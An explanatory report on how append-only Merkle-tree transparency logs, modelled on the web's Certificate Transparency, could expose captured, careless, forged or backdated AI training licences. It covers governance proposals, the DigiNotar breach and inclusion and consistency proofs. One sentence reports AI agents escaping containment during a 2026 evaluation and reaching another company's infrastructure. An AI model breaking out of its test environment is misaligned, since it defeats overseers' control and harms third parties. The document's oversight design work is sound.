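# Append-only transparency logs for detecting improperly issued AI training licences

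## What is an AI training licence, and why is a valid signature not enough?

An append-only transparency log is a record that grows only at its end and lets outsiders check whether its operator has altered or removed an earlier entry. The web has used such logs for over a decade, in a system called Certificate Transparency (CT), to expose false certificates. Certificates are the signed files that browsers use to tell a real website from an impostor's copy. The same technique could be used for AI training licences, which are signed permissions from a national authority to carry out a large AI training run. If many countries honour each other's licences, one captured or careless authority can let a dangerous run go ahead in any of them. A log would make it hard to issue such a licence in secret.

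No international training licence exists as of December 2026, and nobody appears to have published a design for a log of such licences. The web's logs are well documented, but how similar logs would work for licences has to be inferred.

### The licensing arrangement

An AI training licence is a digitally signed permission from a national authority (the issuer) for a developer (the licensee) to carry out a specified training run within stated limits. In training, the developer builds a model by running a very large computation over data, and the largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips. The chips are usually in a third party's data centre, and that third party (the provider) must check the licence before it runs the job.

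A workable licence would have to name the licensee and the site, cap the amount of computation, state its period of validity and list conditions, such as a safety evaluation that the developer must pass first. The developer applies for the licence, the issuer reviews the application and signs the licence, and the developer gives the signed file to the provider. The provider checks the signature against a list of issuers' public keys, compares the terms with the requested job, and releases the chips if both checks pass.

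The last part of the arrangement is mutual acceptance, under which the participating states agree on common rules and a provider in one state will run a job licensed by any other. Developers rent computing power across borders, so without mutual acceptance they would need a separate licence in each state where they rented chips. But mutual acceptance also makes every provider depend on every issuer. Suppose, for illustration only, that each issuer has a 2 per cent chance in a given year of signing at least one licence it should not have signed, and that these failures are independent. With fifteen issuers, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26 per cent. At 5 per cent per issuer, it is about 54 per cent. A developer looking for a bad licence would have better odds than if it picked an issuer at random, because it can apply to whichever one seems weakest.

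In a hypothetical licensing agreement among fifteen states, the states' issuers have signed about 200 training licences in total. Developer D wants to carry out a training run that requires an independent safety evaluation under the agreed rules, but D has not passed one. The issuer in state A signs a licence for D anyway and tells nobody else. D takes the licence to provider P, whose data centre is in state B. P checks the signature, finds it valid and starts the run.

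### What exists as of December 2026

The closest published scheme is the International AI Organization that Trager, Harack and colleagues propose in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It would certify whole jurisdictions and leave national regulators to oversee firms, much as international bodies already do in aviation and shipping. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export chips to them. Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that even a very partial consensus among a few major players could start such a regime.

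One version of the standards would require each state to license frontier models, the firms that train them, and large data centres. Developers would need a licence for any frontier model above a computation threshold. Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) as an example, which regulators would have to adjust over time. The threshold for data centres might be 1,000 high-end chips. Licensed data centres could not provide computing power to unlicensed firms or for unlicensed projects, so they would have to check customers' licences. Having states accept each other's individual licences would go a step further. Certification supports this step, because a regulator that has passed an international assessment gives other states some reason to trust its licences. But the assessment covers a state's laws and its capacity to enforce them,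 so a regulator could pass it and still sign a licence that it should have refused.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe how a provider acting as the checkpoint can secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. The simplest form of enforcement is to withhold large amounts of computing power until the developer proves that it has the required approvals. They think providers can probably identify a large customer, recognise a large training run and count the operations it uses. Without direct access to the customer's code and data, providers cannot at present confirm finer details, such as which data went into the run or whether the developer carried out a particular evaluation. P could therefore tell that D was exceeding its ceiling, but would have to rely on the issuer's claim that D had passed its evaluation.

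That work has limits. Several leading developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with companies that do, so the provider may in effect be the licensee. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house computing, but those duties would then fall on a party with an interest in the outcome. Their case study is a 2023 US executive order that the Trump administration rescinded in January 2025, and they leave international questions, especially legal ones, largely to later research.

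Diplomats have moved more slowly than these designs. On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Twenty-two leaders signed it (Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*), but the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, did not. The signatories want mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to do their work. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*) that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

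Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thinks it is too late to ask for a pause but sees a use for institutions that set safeguards and standards. For verification he pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material. A similar international agency for AI would deal directly with developers. Trager and colleagues prefer to leave that contact to domestic regulators, because states with leading laboratories worry about losing secrets to an international inspectorate and because a national regulator can respond faster to a violation. Their preference is reasonable, but leaving licensing to domestic regulators creates many issuers, some of which will be weaker than others.

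Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues against licensing altogether. In a paper of 16 November 2026, summarised by Biometric Update, he accepts that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anyone commits an offence, but he proposes a targeted preventive layer of confidential notification to a regulator, a risk assessment, mitigation, and different levels of access for different users. These duties would apply only where there is both serious cyber capability and foreseeable exposure, so smaller developers and legitimate security research would not face broad pre-release requirements. Under his approach there would be no improper licences, because there would be no national signature for a foreign provider to rely on, but the provider would also have nothing to check before a training run.

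The latest and smallest step came on 23 November, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. He was speaking at the close of a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He wants the framework in place by next year with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December. Biometric Update notes that even for Singapore's convention, it is still an open question whether one country would recognise another's evaluation. Countries would need to settle that question before accepting each other's licences.

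In the United States, the word "licence" has come up mostly in discussions of model release. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators. A Hoover Institution paper points out that the order rules out being read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. In the same month, the Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, and Anthropic had to disable them for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result a licensing regime, but both models had finished training long before the order. According to TechCentral, the rival plans of Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who each head a laboratory, also concern which models may reach the market.

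A check at release comes too late to prevent some incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face, before any customer had the system. This supports an earlier check, although a training licence alone would not have secured the test environment.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. SHA-256, the function that CT uses, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file gives the same hash on every computer. If someone changes one digit of a licence, say the ceiling from 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁶, the new hash bears no visible relation to the old one. There are more possible files than possible hashes, so some files must share a hash, but nobody knows a practical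 way to find two that do. Anyone who holds a file's hash can therefore check later whether a file they are given is the original.

A digital signature adds a pair of keys to this. The issuer generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to every provider. To sign a licence L, the issuer's software computes the hash H(L) and combines it with the private key to produce a signature σ:

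σ = Sign(private key, H(L))

The provider then runs a second procedure, Verify(public key, L, σ), which returns yes or no. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a σ that passes this check, and a σ made for one licence fails for any other.

If Verify returns yes, someone with the use of the private key signed the licence, and the licence has not changed since. Verify takes only the public key, the licence and the signature as inputs, and none of these is evidence of whether D passed an evaluation, who used the key, when they signed, or who else knows the licence exists. The licence may well include a date and a statement about the evaluation, but these are assertions by whoever signed it.

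### Four kinds of improper issuance

Improper issuance means issuing a licence that the agreed rules do not allow, whether because the issuer has been captured, was careless or had its signing key stolen. It can take four forms.

A **covert licence** comes from a captured issuer. The issuer's own government may have captured it to help a national champion get ahead, or a developer may have bribed an official. The staff use the genuine key on purpose and have a motive to hide the licence. D's licence from state A is an example.

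A **careless licence** is one that an issuer signs without meaning harm, even though the applicant has not met the conditions. For example, an official might accept the developer's own summary instead of the evaluator's report. Nobody is hiding anything, but the licence may sit in an open file for years without anyone comparing it with the evidence.

A **forged licence** is one signed by an intruder who has copied A's private key or taken over the machine that holds it. Verify checks whether the signature was made with A's key but cannot check who used the key, so a forged licence passes just as one signed by A's staff would.

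An **overreaching licence** bears a false date or exceeds what the issuer may grant. Suppose the fifteen states withdraw A's right to license very large runs from 1 March. On 10 March, A's issuer signs a licence for such a run and dates it 20 February. The signature is valid even though the date is false. A might also license a run above the limit that the agreement allows it. P could catch the excess by comparing the licence with a published list of each issuer's powers, which is a separate check from verifying the signature. That comparison would not reveal the false date unless somebody independent of A had recorded when the licence first appeared.

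P might try the obvious precaution of asking A's issuer to confirm the licence. That helps less than one might expect.

| Kind of licence | Result of the signature check | What A's issuer would probably answer |
|---|---|---|
| Covert | Valid | "Yes, it is ours" |
| Careless | Valid | "Yes, it is ours", in good faith |
| Forged with a stolen key | Valid | "We have no record of it", unless the thief also controls the records |
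| Backdated or beyond the issuer's authority | Valid | "Yes, it is ours", with the false date or the excess repeated |

Asking A to confirm the licence would detect the use of a stolen key but not the other three cases, because in those A itself is at fault. Protecting the key better also helps only against theft. In the other three cases, P needs a check from outside A, which the other thirteen states could provide only if they knew the licence existed.

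### The same problem on the web

The web ran into this problem in 2011. Browsers trust a few hundred keys that belong to certificate authorities, organisations that sign certificates stating which public key belongs to which website. This closely resembles the licensing system, with the authority as the issuer, the website as the licensee and the browser as the provider. At that time, any authority on a browser's list could issue a certificate that the browser would accept for any website.

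In June 2011, an intruder broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and on 10 July used them to issue a certificate for Google's domains. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July, according to its parent company, but did not disclose it. Meanwhile, someone able to redirect internet traffic in Iran used the certificate to intercept and read Gmail users' traffic while their browsers showed a secure connection. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated for the Dutch government, identified some 300,000 Iranian Gmail users as the main target and suspected the Iranian government. Nobody had been charged as of 2013, and the attacker's identity remains disputed.

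The certificate was discovered on 28 August, seven weeks after it was issued, and only because Google had built a list of the expected keys for its own sites into its Chrome browser. The certificate's signature was valid throughout, but Chrome raised an alarm when it compared the certificate with that list. Chrome had no such list for sites outside Google's control.

DigiNotar admitted to dozens of fraudulent certificates, including some for Yahoo!, Mozilla and the Tor Project. Google blocked 247, and the final known total is at least 531. DigiNotar could not guarantee that it had revoked them all, and neither it nor anyone else had a complete list of what the intruder had signed.

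Without such a list, browser makers could hardly tell good certificates from bad, and around 29 August they began to reject every certificate issued under DigiNotar's own name. DigiNotar also issued certificates for Dutch public services, including the state's login system for citizens, and the government at first asked browser makers to keep accepting these. It withdrew the request when Fox-IT found traces of the intruder on the machines that issued them as well. On 3 September the government took over DigiNotar's systems, and on 20 September the company went bankrupt.

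States that discovered one bad licence from A would face a similar choice. If they did not know what else A's key had signed, they could either reject all of A's licences, which would halt properly approved runs in several countries, or keep accepting all of them, including D's.

In response to the events of that summer, engineers at Google began work in 2011 on Certificate Transparency, a system in which authorities enter their certificates in public logs so that a website's owner can see every certificate issued in its name, whoever signed it. Major browsers now refuse certificates that come without evidence of logging, and the logs later exposed improper certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest authorities. Under an equivalent rule for training licences, P would turn D away unless the licence was in a log that all fifteen states could read. State A could still sign any licence,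 but D could use it only if others could find it in the log, and it would have to stay there even if A or the log's operator wanted to remove it.

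## How does a log prove that nothing in it was changed or removed?

Certificate Transparency hashes the log in stages, in a structure called a Merkle tree, so a reader can check one entry, or the log's whole history, using a few intermediate hashes instead of the entries. The fifteen states could also protect the log without a Merkle tree or any proofs if each kept a full copy and compared it from time to time with the operator's version. But everyone who relies on the log would then have to hold all of it, including provider P, which may want to know about only one licence. If the operator published a single hash of the whole file, a reader would still need the whole file to recompute it.

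*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), published as RFC 6962, specified the Merkle tree for the web's certificate logs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling replaced it with *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* but kept the tree. They also note that the mechanism would work for any binary data, given some rule about what may enter the log, so it would work for signed licences.

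### From eight licences to one hash

Suppose the log holds eight licences, L₁ to L₈, in order of arrival. L₆ is the licence that state A's issuer signed for developer D without the required evaluation. A had to log it because P now rejects unlogged licences.

The operator first hashes each licence separately. With H for SHA-256, the hash of the first licence is

h₁ = H(0x00 ‖ L₁)

The sign ‖ means joining strings end to end, and 0x00 is a single byte with the value zero. The eight results, h₁ to h₈, are the leaves of the tree. The operator then joins neighbouring leaves in pairs, puts a byte with the value one in front, and hashes again:

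h₁₋₂ = H(0x01 ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂)

The same step gives h₃₋₄, h₅₋₆ and h₇₋₈. Repeating it on these three hashes and h₁₋₂ gives h₁₋₄ and h₅₋₈, and repeating it once more gives a single hash for the whole log, the root R₈.

```
                       R₈
                /              \
          h₁₋₄                    h₅₋₈
        /      \                /      \
    h₁₋₂        h₃₋₄        h₅₋₆        h₇₋₈
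    /  \        /  \        /  \        /  \
  h₁    h₂    h₃    h₄    h₅    h₆    h₇    h₈
  |     |     |     |     |     |     |     |
  L₁    L₂    L₃    L₄    L₅    L₆    L₇    L₈
```

If anyone changes a single character of L₆, h₆ changes, and so do h₅₋₆, h₅₋₈ and R₈. The other hashes stay the same.

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a log entry. Without them, h₁₋₂ would be the hash of the 64-byte string h₁ ‖ h₂, and someone could claim that this string was itself an entry. The claim would pass the check because the string's hash would match the value at that point in the tree. A log of eight licences would then have the same root as a log of four meaningless strings. With the prefixes, the inputs for leaves and higher nodes always begin with different bytes, so no string can serve as both.

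Most of the time a log will not hold a convenient number of entries. For n entries, the operator splits the list after the first k, where k is the largest power of two smaller than n. It builds a tree on each part by the same rule and hashes the two roots together. When the log had only six licences, k was 4, and the root was

R₆ = H(0x01 ‖ h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₆)

The number of entries alone determines the tree's shape, so the operator cannot choose how to arrange them, and a completed block keeps its hash as the log grows. For example, h₁₋₄ has the same value in a log of six, eight or eight thousand licences. This makes short proofs about the log's past possible. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) relies on this property in a draft design that would build logging into web certificates themselves. The log's tree is essentially the "history tree" from *Efficient Data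 Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009), except in how incomplete trees are handled.

Finally, the operator signs a short statement, called the tree head, that contains the root, the number of entries and the time. The operator signs with its own key, not an issuer's, and the signature commits it to those eight licences in that order. A reader who keeps the tree head can produce it later if the operator claims that the log held something else. CT requires each tree head to carry a later time than the one before. If no new entries arrive for a while, the operator signs the same root again with a new time, so that readers know the log is still working.

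### Proving that a licence is in the log

D gives L₆ to P, and P wants to know whether it is in the log. P has the latest tree head, with the root R₈ and the size 8, but none of the other seven licences. What it needs is an inclusion proof, which here consists of three hashes: h₅, h₇₋₈ and h₁₋₄. With these and L₆ itself, P can climb from the leaf to the root:

```
h₆    =  H(0x00 ‖ L₆)
h₅₋₆  =  H(0x01 ‖ h₅ ‖ h₆)
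h₅₋₈  =  H(0x01 ‖ h₅₋₆ ‖ h₇₋₈)
root  =  H(0x01 ‖ h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈)
```

If the last line equals R₈, then L₆ is in the log behind that tree head.

P also needs to know whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right, which it can work out from the licence's position. CT counts from zero, so L₆ is number 5, or 101 in binary. Read from the right, each 1 puts the supplied hash on the left and each 0 puts it on the right, which gives left, right, left, as in the calculation above. Incomplete trees need one extra rule. The procedure in version 2.0 also rejects any proof with too many or too few hashes for the size of the tree.

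D cannot feasibly use a made-up proof to pass off an unlogged licence as logged. D can choose the three hashes freely, but the last line must still come out as R₈. D has no feasible way to find other inputs with that hash, so the inputs to that line have to be the real h₁₋₄ and h₅₋₈. The same reasoning fixes the inputs at each level below, down to the leaf, where the only input that works is L₆. If someone found a practical way to make two inputs share a hash, the argument would fail, and the operator would have to move to another hash function.

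An inclusion proof needs no signature. Crosby and Wallach point out that the proof either fits the signed tree head or does not, regardless of who supplied it. P could therefore accept the three hashes from D, whom it has no reason to trust, as long as it got the tree head from the operator and checked the operator's signature.

### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof covers only one tree head, so it doesn't assure P that the log will still contain L₆ next month. The operator could include L₆ in Monday's tree and build Tuesday's without it, and each tree would be valid on its own. Crosby and Wallach saw this as the special difficulty with an untrusted operator, because older designs could detect tampering within a snapshot but couldn't efficiently compare one snapshot with the next.

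A consistency proof makes that comparison. Suppose that state C stored the tree head with R₆ when the log had six entries, and has now received the one with R₈. The proof consists of three hashes: h₁₋₄, which covers entries 1 to 4; h₅₋₆, which covers entries 5 and 6; and h₇₋₈, which covers the two new ones. C uses them to rebuild both roots:

```
old root  =  H(0x01 ‖ h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₆)            compare with R₆

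h₅₋₈      =  H(0x01 ‖ h₅₋₆ ‖ h₇₋₈)
new root  =  H(0x01 ‖ h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈)            compare with R₈
```

C uses the hashes h₁₋₄ and h₅₋₆ to calculate both the old root and the new one. If the old root matches, these hashes must represent the six licences that the operator committed to earlier. If the new root also matches, the new log starts with the same six licences in the same order, and only entries 7 and 8 were added. C can check all this without seeing any of the licences.

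The number of hashes in a proof depends on the two sizes. The proof from four entries to eight is the single hash h₅₋₈, because C already has the old root, h₁₋₄. The proof from three entries to seven takes four hashes, because the old tree ended in the middle of a pair. After a successful check, C can discard the old tree head and keep only the new one. If C has verified the step from six entries to eight and later verifies the step from eight to eleven, it knows that the first six are still there.

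### What happens when someone removes a licence

After C has stored R₆, A's government wants D's licence to disappear, and the log operator agrees to help. Before signing the eight-entry tree head, the operator swaps L₆ for a harmless licence, L₆′. This changes h₅₋₆ to h₅₋₆′ and the root to R₈′. The operator signs R₈′, and C asks for a consistency proof. The operator must now choose which hash to send for entries 5 and 6.

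| Hash sent for entries 5 and 6 | Old root that C computes | New root that C computes |
|---|---|---|
| The original h₅₋₆ | R₆, which matches | R₈, but the signed tree head has R₈′ |
| The altered h₅₋₆′ | Not R₆ | R₈′, which matches |

Any other value fails the comparison with R₆, and changing h₁₋₄ does not help, because R₆ fixes that hash too. Either way, one of C's two comparisons fails. P would also notice if D presented L₆ now, since no list of hashes leads from L₆ to R₈′.

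Deleting L₆ would also be detected. The later licences would each move up one place, so L₇ would become the sixth entry. The hash for entries 5 and 6 would become H(0x01 ‖ h₅ ‖ h₇), and C's check would fail at the same point. If the operator instead cut the log back to its first five entries and started again from there, C would receive a tree head with a later time but a smaller size than the one it has, and an append-only log cannot shrink. If the operator waited until new licences had brought the size back to six or more, the consistency check would detect the replacement.

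All of this depends on C having a tree head that covers L₆. If C's last one had covered only five entries, the operator could have replaced the sixth and the log would still have been consistent with C's tree head. Crosby and Wallach therefore require whoever submits an entry to pass the resulting tree head to auditors immediately, and they assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. They say that nobody can detect tampering if nobody ever examines the log. Less frequent checks will still detect a permanent removal, because it will fail the next check against any stored tree head that covers the missing entry, but they give D more time to finish its run.

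*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a log that has no outside copies. It follows the RFC 6962 model and records what AI agents do on a person's own computer. The log resists tampering by the agents, but someone with full control of the machine could edit the stored entries and rebuild a valid tree from them. Zhang proposes defending against this with secure hardware and copies of the root kept elsewhere. A national log operator has the same kind of control over its own machines, so the other states would need to store tree heads themselves.

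### How long the proofs are

Each step up the tree takes one 32-byte hash and doubles the number of entries covered. An inclusion proof for a log of n entries therefore needs at most log₂(n) hashes, rounded up. For a log of 200 licences, that is 8 hashes, because 200 is between 2⁷ (128) and 2⁸ (256). A consistency proof can need one more, for a total of 9 hashes, or 288 bytes.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof, at most | Size | Later entries that a hash chain would have to include, on average |
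|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes | about 4 |
| 200 | 8 | 256 bytes | about 100 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes | about 5,000 |
| 80 million | 27 | 864 bytes | about 40 million |

Zhang measured 448 bytes at 10,000 entries. Crosby and Wallach report a complete proof of about 3 KB from their prototype for a log of 80 million events. That is more than the 864 bytes in the table, partly because their proofs also include the path to the newest entry.

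The last column refers to an older and simpler design. In a hash chain, the operator hashes each new licence together with the result for everything before it:

c₆ = H(c₅ ‖ L₆)

The latest value, c₈, fixes the entire log just as R₈ does. If someone changes L₃, c₃ changes and so does every value after it. To show that L₆ is in the chain, however, the operator must supply c₅ and every entry after L₆, so that P can recompute the chain to its end. With 200 licences in the log, P would have to work through 194 others to check this one. In Crosby and Wallach's log of 80 million events, a chain would need 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB at 20 bytes each, compared with those 3 KB for the tree.

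A log built as a hash chain gives the same protection as one built as a hash tree. Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023), in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*, modelled both designs and tested them against the same list of properties using ProVerif, a program that checks security protocols. For example, a valid proof must exist for every entry in the log and for nothing else, an entry must stay provable as the log grows, and two different logs must never have the same final hash. Proofs grow in proportion to the size of the log in the chain, but only with its logarithm in the tree.

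A chain is also a reasonable choice for anyone who reads every entry anyway. To show C that the log has grown from six licences to eight, the operator would send just L₇ and L₈. Crosby and Wallach accept that chains work when there are few events or when every auditor already receives all of them. Both conditions would probably hold for 200 training licences, so a log of that size could work without a tree. Any state that kept all 200 could also rebuild the whole tree with 399 hash operations, which take an ordinary computer well under a second. The tree's short proofs would matter most to a provider that holds one licence and does not want to read the rest, or perhaps has no right to.

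### What the proofs leave open

An inclusion proof for L₆ shows that the log contains L₆, word for word. The proof is equally valid if L₆ falsely states that D passed an independent evaluation. Laurie and colleagues state that logs do not detect bad certificates by themselves and that interested parties have to look for them.

The order of entries gives a partial check on dates. Take the licence that A's issuer signed on 10 March and backdated to 20 February. If C received a tree head on 9 March that covered six entries, and this licence is the seventh, then it entered the log after the operator signed that tree head. A could reply that it signed the licence on time but submitted it late, so the states would have to agree that the date of entry counts.

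The proofs are also much better at showing that an entry is present than that one is absent. The tree keeps entries in order of arrival, not by licensee. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of transparency logs, notes that looking up particular certificates in such a tree takes proofs as long as the log itself. *Certificate Transparency with Enhancements and Short Proofs* (Singh, Sengupta and Ruj, 2017) compares logging schemes and lists no proof of absence for Google's design. A state that wanted to know whether D held any other licence would therefore have to read every entry. That is a small burden with 200 licences, unlike with billions of certificates.

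C also can't tell from its own checks whether P sees the same tree. An operator could maintain one log with L₆ for P and another with L₆′ for everyone else, and both would pass their consistency checks as long as the readers never compared tree heads. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge in version 2.0 that an operator can get around auditing in this way, and that without another mechanism, users have to treat the log as a trusted third party.

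The largest gap is that these proofs can't reveal a licence that was never logged. If A signs a licence for D but doesn't submit it, the log has no leaf for it, R₆ and R₈ are the same as if the licence didn't exist, and every proof C requests will succeed. C could learn of the licence only if D had to log it before P would release the chips.

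## How would a licence enter the log, and what would a provider check?

A provider would refuse unlogged licences much as browsers refuse unlogged certificates, but it has much more time to check than a browser does and can demand stronger evidence.

### How a certificate gets into a log

Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, describes the sequence that the web uses today:

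1. A website's owner asks a certificate authority for a certificate, and the authority checks that the owner controls the website's address.
2. The authority prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate plus a mark that makes browsers reject it.
3. The authority sends the precertificate to at least two logs.
4. Each log's operator checks that the precertificate comes from a recognised authority and returns a logging promise, which is a signed undertaking to add the entry by a deadline. CT calls this a signed certificate timestamp.
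5. The authority copies the promises into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the owner.
6. When someone visits the website, their browser checks the authority's signature and the operators' signatures on the promises.
7. The operators add the entry to their trees before the deadline. The time they have, called the maximum merge delay, is typically up to 24 hours.

The precertificate is needed because the authority's signature covers everything in the final certificate, including the operators' promises. The authority can't finish the certificate until it has those promises, and the operators need to see the contents before they can promise to log them. Each operator's signature also covers the contents, so nobody can move a promise from one certificate to another.

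Promises let an authority deliver a certificate within seconds, even if an operator takes hours to update its tree. But step 6 can then come before step 7, so a browser may accept a certificate that isn't in any log yet. The browser doesn't check later. Treitz found that Chrome, Firefox and Safari never request an inclusion proof, because doing so would slow the connection and tell the log's operator which website the user was visiting. If an operator breaks its promise, someone else has to discover that through an audit.

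Version 2.0 of the standard (RFC 9162), published in December 2021, lets websites supply an inclusion proof along with the promise. Treitz knows of no implementation of it, and browsers still follow the 2013 version.

Most of the web's roles have a counterpart in licensing:

| On the web | In licensing | What would be different |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | Issuer, such as A's | Authorities sign tens of millions of certificates a day; the fifteen issuers have signed about 200 licences in total |
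| Website owner | Licensee D | A false certificate harms the owner, but an improper licence benefits D |
| Browser | Provider P | A browser has a fraction of a second to decide, while P has hours or days |
| Browser makers, who set the rules | The fifteen states | Browser makers can build a rule into their software, but states have to make providers follow it |
| Log operator | Log operator | Very few entries, so anyone with access can read them all |
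| Logging promise | Inclusion proof | P can wait until the licence is actually in the log |
| Monitors, often working for website owners | Other states, and anyone else with access | They look for breaches of the licensing rules, not for their own names |

### Why an issuer would submit its licences

A's issuer submits L₆ only because P will otherwise turn D away.

Logging on the web was voluntary at first. Google launched the first log in March 2013, and DigiCert became the first certificate authority to take part that September. In 2015 Google made Chrome require logging for new Extended Validation certificates, for which authorities carry out extra identity checks. In June 2016 Google extended the requirement to all new certificates from Symantec, which had issued 187 without the domain owners' knowledge. In spring 2018 Chrome began requiring logging for every new certificate. Chrome had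 so many users that this rule effectively applied to all websites, as Hardenize (2021) notes. That October Apple introduced a similar rule, which also covered apps on its devices. Firefox began requiring logging on desktop computers in February 2025 and on Android that November.

Certificates valid for up to 180 days now need two promises from different operators, and longer-lived certificates need three from at least two operators. By Treitz's count, Chrome and Firefox each accept logs from seven operators and Safari from eight. According to LWN, browsers typically refuse to trust an authority that does not take part in CT.

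Providers would have less leverage than browsers. A website has to work in every major browser, so Chrome's refusal alone was enough to change what certificate authorities did, but D needs only one provider with enough chips. If providers in fourteen states refuse unlogged licences and one in the fifteenth accepts them, D can take its licence there without showing it to anyone else. The states would therefore have to require every provider large enough to host a licensed run to check the log, perhaps as a condition of the data centre's own licence. A complicit provider could still break the rule.

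Logging would be easier to introduce for training licences in one respect, because no training licences exist yet and the states could require logging from the first one. Chrome applied its rules only to newly issued certificates because websites were already using millions of unlogged ones.

### Logging as part of issuing

Browser makers are preparing a design that puts logging first, mainly because of the size of signatures. Quantum computers may eventually break the signatures that certificates use today, and the replacements are much longer. A common current signature takes 64 bytes, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA-44, one of the smaller replacements. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that a certificate's own signature and two logging promises would take 7,260 bytes with ML-DSA-44. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, estimates that each new connection would need well over 10 kilobytes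 of signatures and keys. It cites research by the internet company Cloudflare showing that a meaningful share of connections would fail at that size.

In the July 2026 draft of Merkle Tree Certificates, by Benjamin and colleagues, each authority keeps its own log. After checking a request, the authority adds an entry to the log and signs the tree head to certify that it issued every entry in the tree. It then sends the log's new state to cosigners, who check that the log has only grown and add their own signatures. Some cosigners, called mirrors, also keep a full copy of the log. The authority then builds the certificate from the website's details, an inclusion proof and the cosignatures.

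Log entries are unsigned, and each contains only a hash of the website's public key, which keeps the log small. A shorter form of certificate has no signatures at all, but it works only in browsers that have recently downloaded a set of checked hashes from the authority's log.

With CT, an authority signs a certificate and logs it as a separate step, whereas a Merkle Tree Certificate becomes valid by being included in the log. Google says in *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) that it is "impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree".

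A browser needs an outside cosignature, as well as an inclusion proof, to establish that anyone besides the authority has seen the tree containing a certificate. Otherwise, an authority could put a certificate in a private tree, sign the root and produce a valid inclusion proof without showing the tree to anyone. The authority's signature and the proof would both pass the browser's checks.

Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, says Chrome will require at least two cosignatures on a full certificate, one from the authority and one from a recognised mirror. Ivezic (2026), in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*, says Apple's September 2026 policy has three-cosignature and seven-day validity rules.

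There is little practical experience with cosigners. Ahmed reports in *Google is rolling out quantum-resistant HTTPS certificates in Chrome* that Google and Cloudflare have been testing the new certificates on live traffic, with about 1,000 in the test early in 2026. Each had an ordinary certificate as a backup. Joe DeBlasio of Google's Chrome team explained in October 2025, when he presented the work of Benjamin and colleagues, that the test had no outside mirrors or witnesses because it was designed around the form without signatures. Google planned a separate test with cosigners and said it would take applications from July 2026. Clements says every participant must also run a mirror that all the participating authorities can use.

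Live use should begin in 2027. Google plans to admit established operators of CT logs in the first quarter and to open a new list of trusted authorities in the third. *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Cloudflare also plans to start issuing certificates in the first quarter, but that its applications to Chrome, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla were still pending on 30 September 2026. Let's Encrypt aims to launch a test service in late 2026 and a full one in 2027. The specification is still a draft, and the July version expires on 7 January 2027.

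### Which design suits licences

P should wait for an inclusion proof rather than accept a promise. With only a promise, D's run could start up to a day before anyone could read L₆, and if the operator was working with A, the licence might never appear in the log.

The browsers' reasons for accepting promises hardly apply to P. A 24-hour delay is intolerable when someone is opening a web page, but it is only 1.7 per cent of a 60-day training run. D could get the licence logged before its rented time on the chips began, so that no chips stood idle. Privacy isn't much of an obstacle either, because D can supply the inclusion proof and P then needs only the latest tree head from the operator. Every reader requests the same tree head, so P's request doesn't reveal which licence it is checking.

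Logging a licence could take fewer steps than logging a web certificate. A signs L₆ and submits it to the log. The log's operator checks that the signature belongs to a recognised issuer, adds the licence and signs a new tree head. Several other states check that the log has only grown and countersign the tree head. The operator then sends A the inclusion proof, and D gives P the licence and the proof together. A would not need to prepare a draft licence first, because the proof is a separate file that A's signature doesn't have to cover.

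This approach takes from Merkle Tree Certificates the rule that a credential is incomplete without an inclusion proof and outside signatures. Merkle Tree Certificates also leaves out individual signatures to save space, which would suit licences less well. D hands its licence over only once, so a few extra kilobytes make no difference. A's signature on L₆ is also direct evidence that A issued the licence, which matters if another body runs the log.

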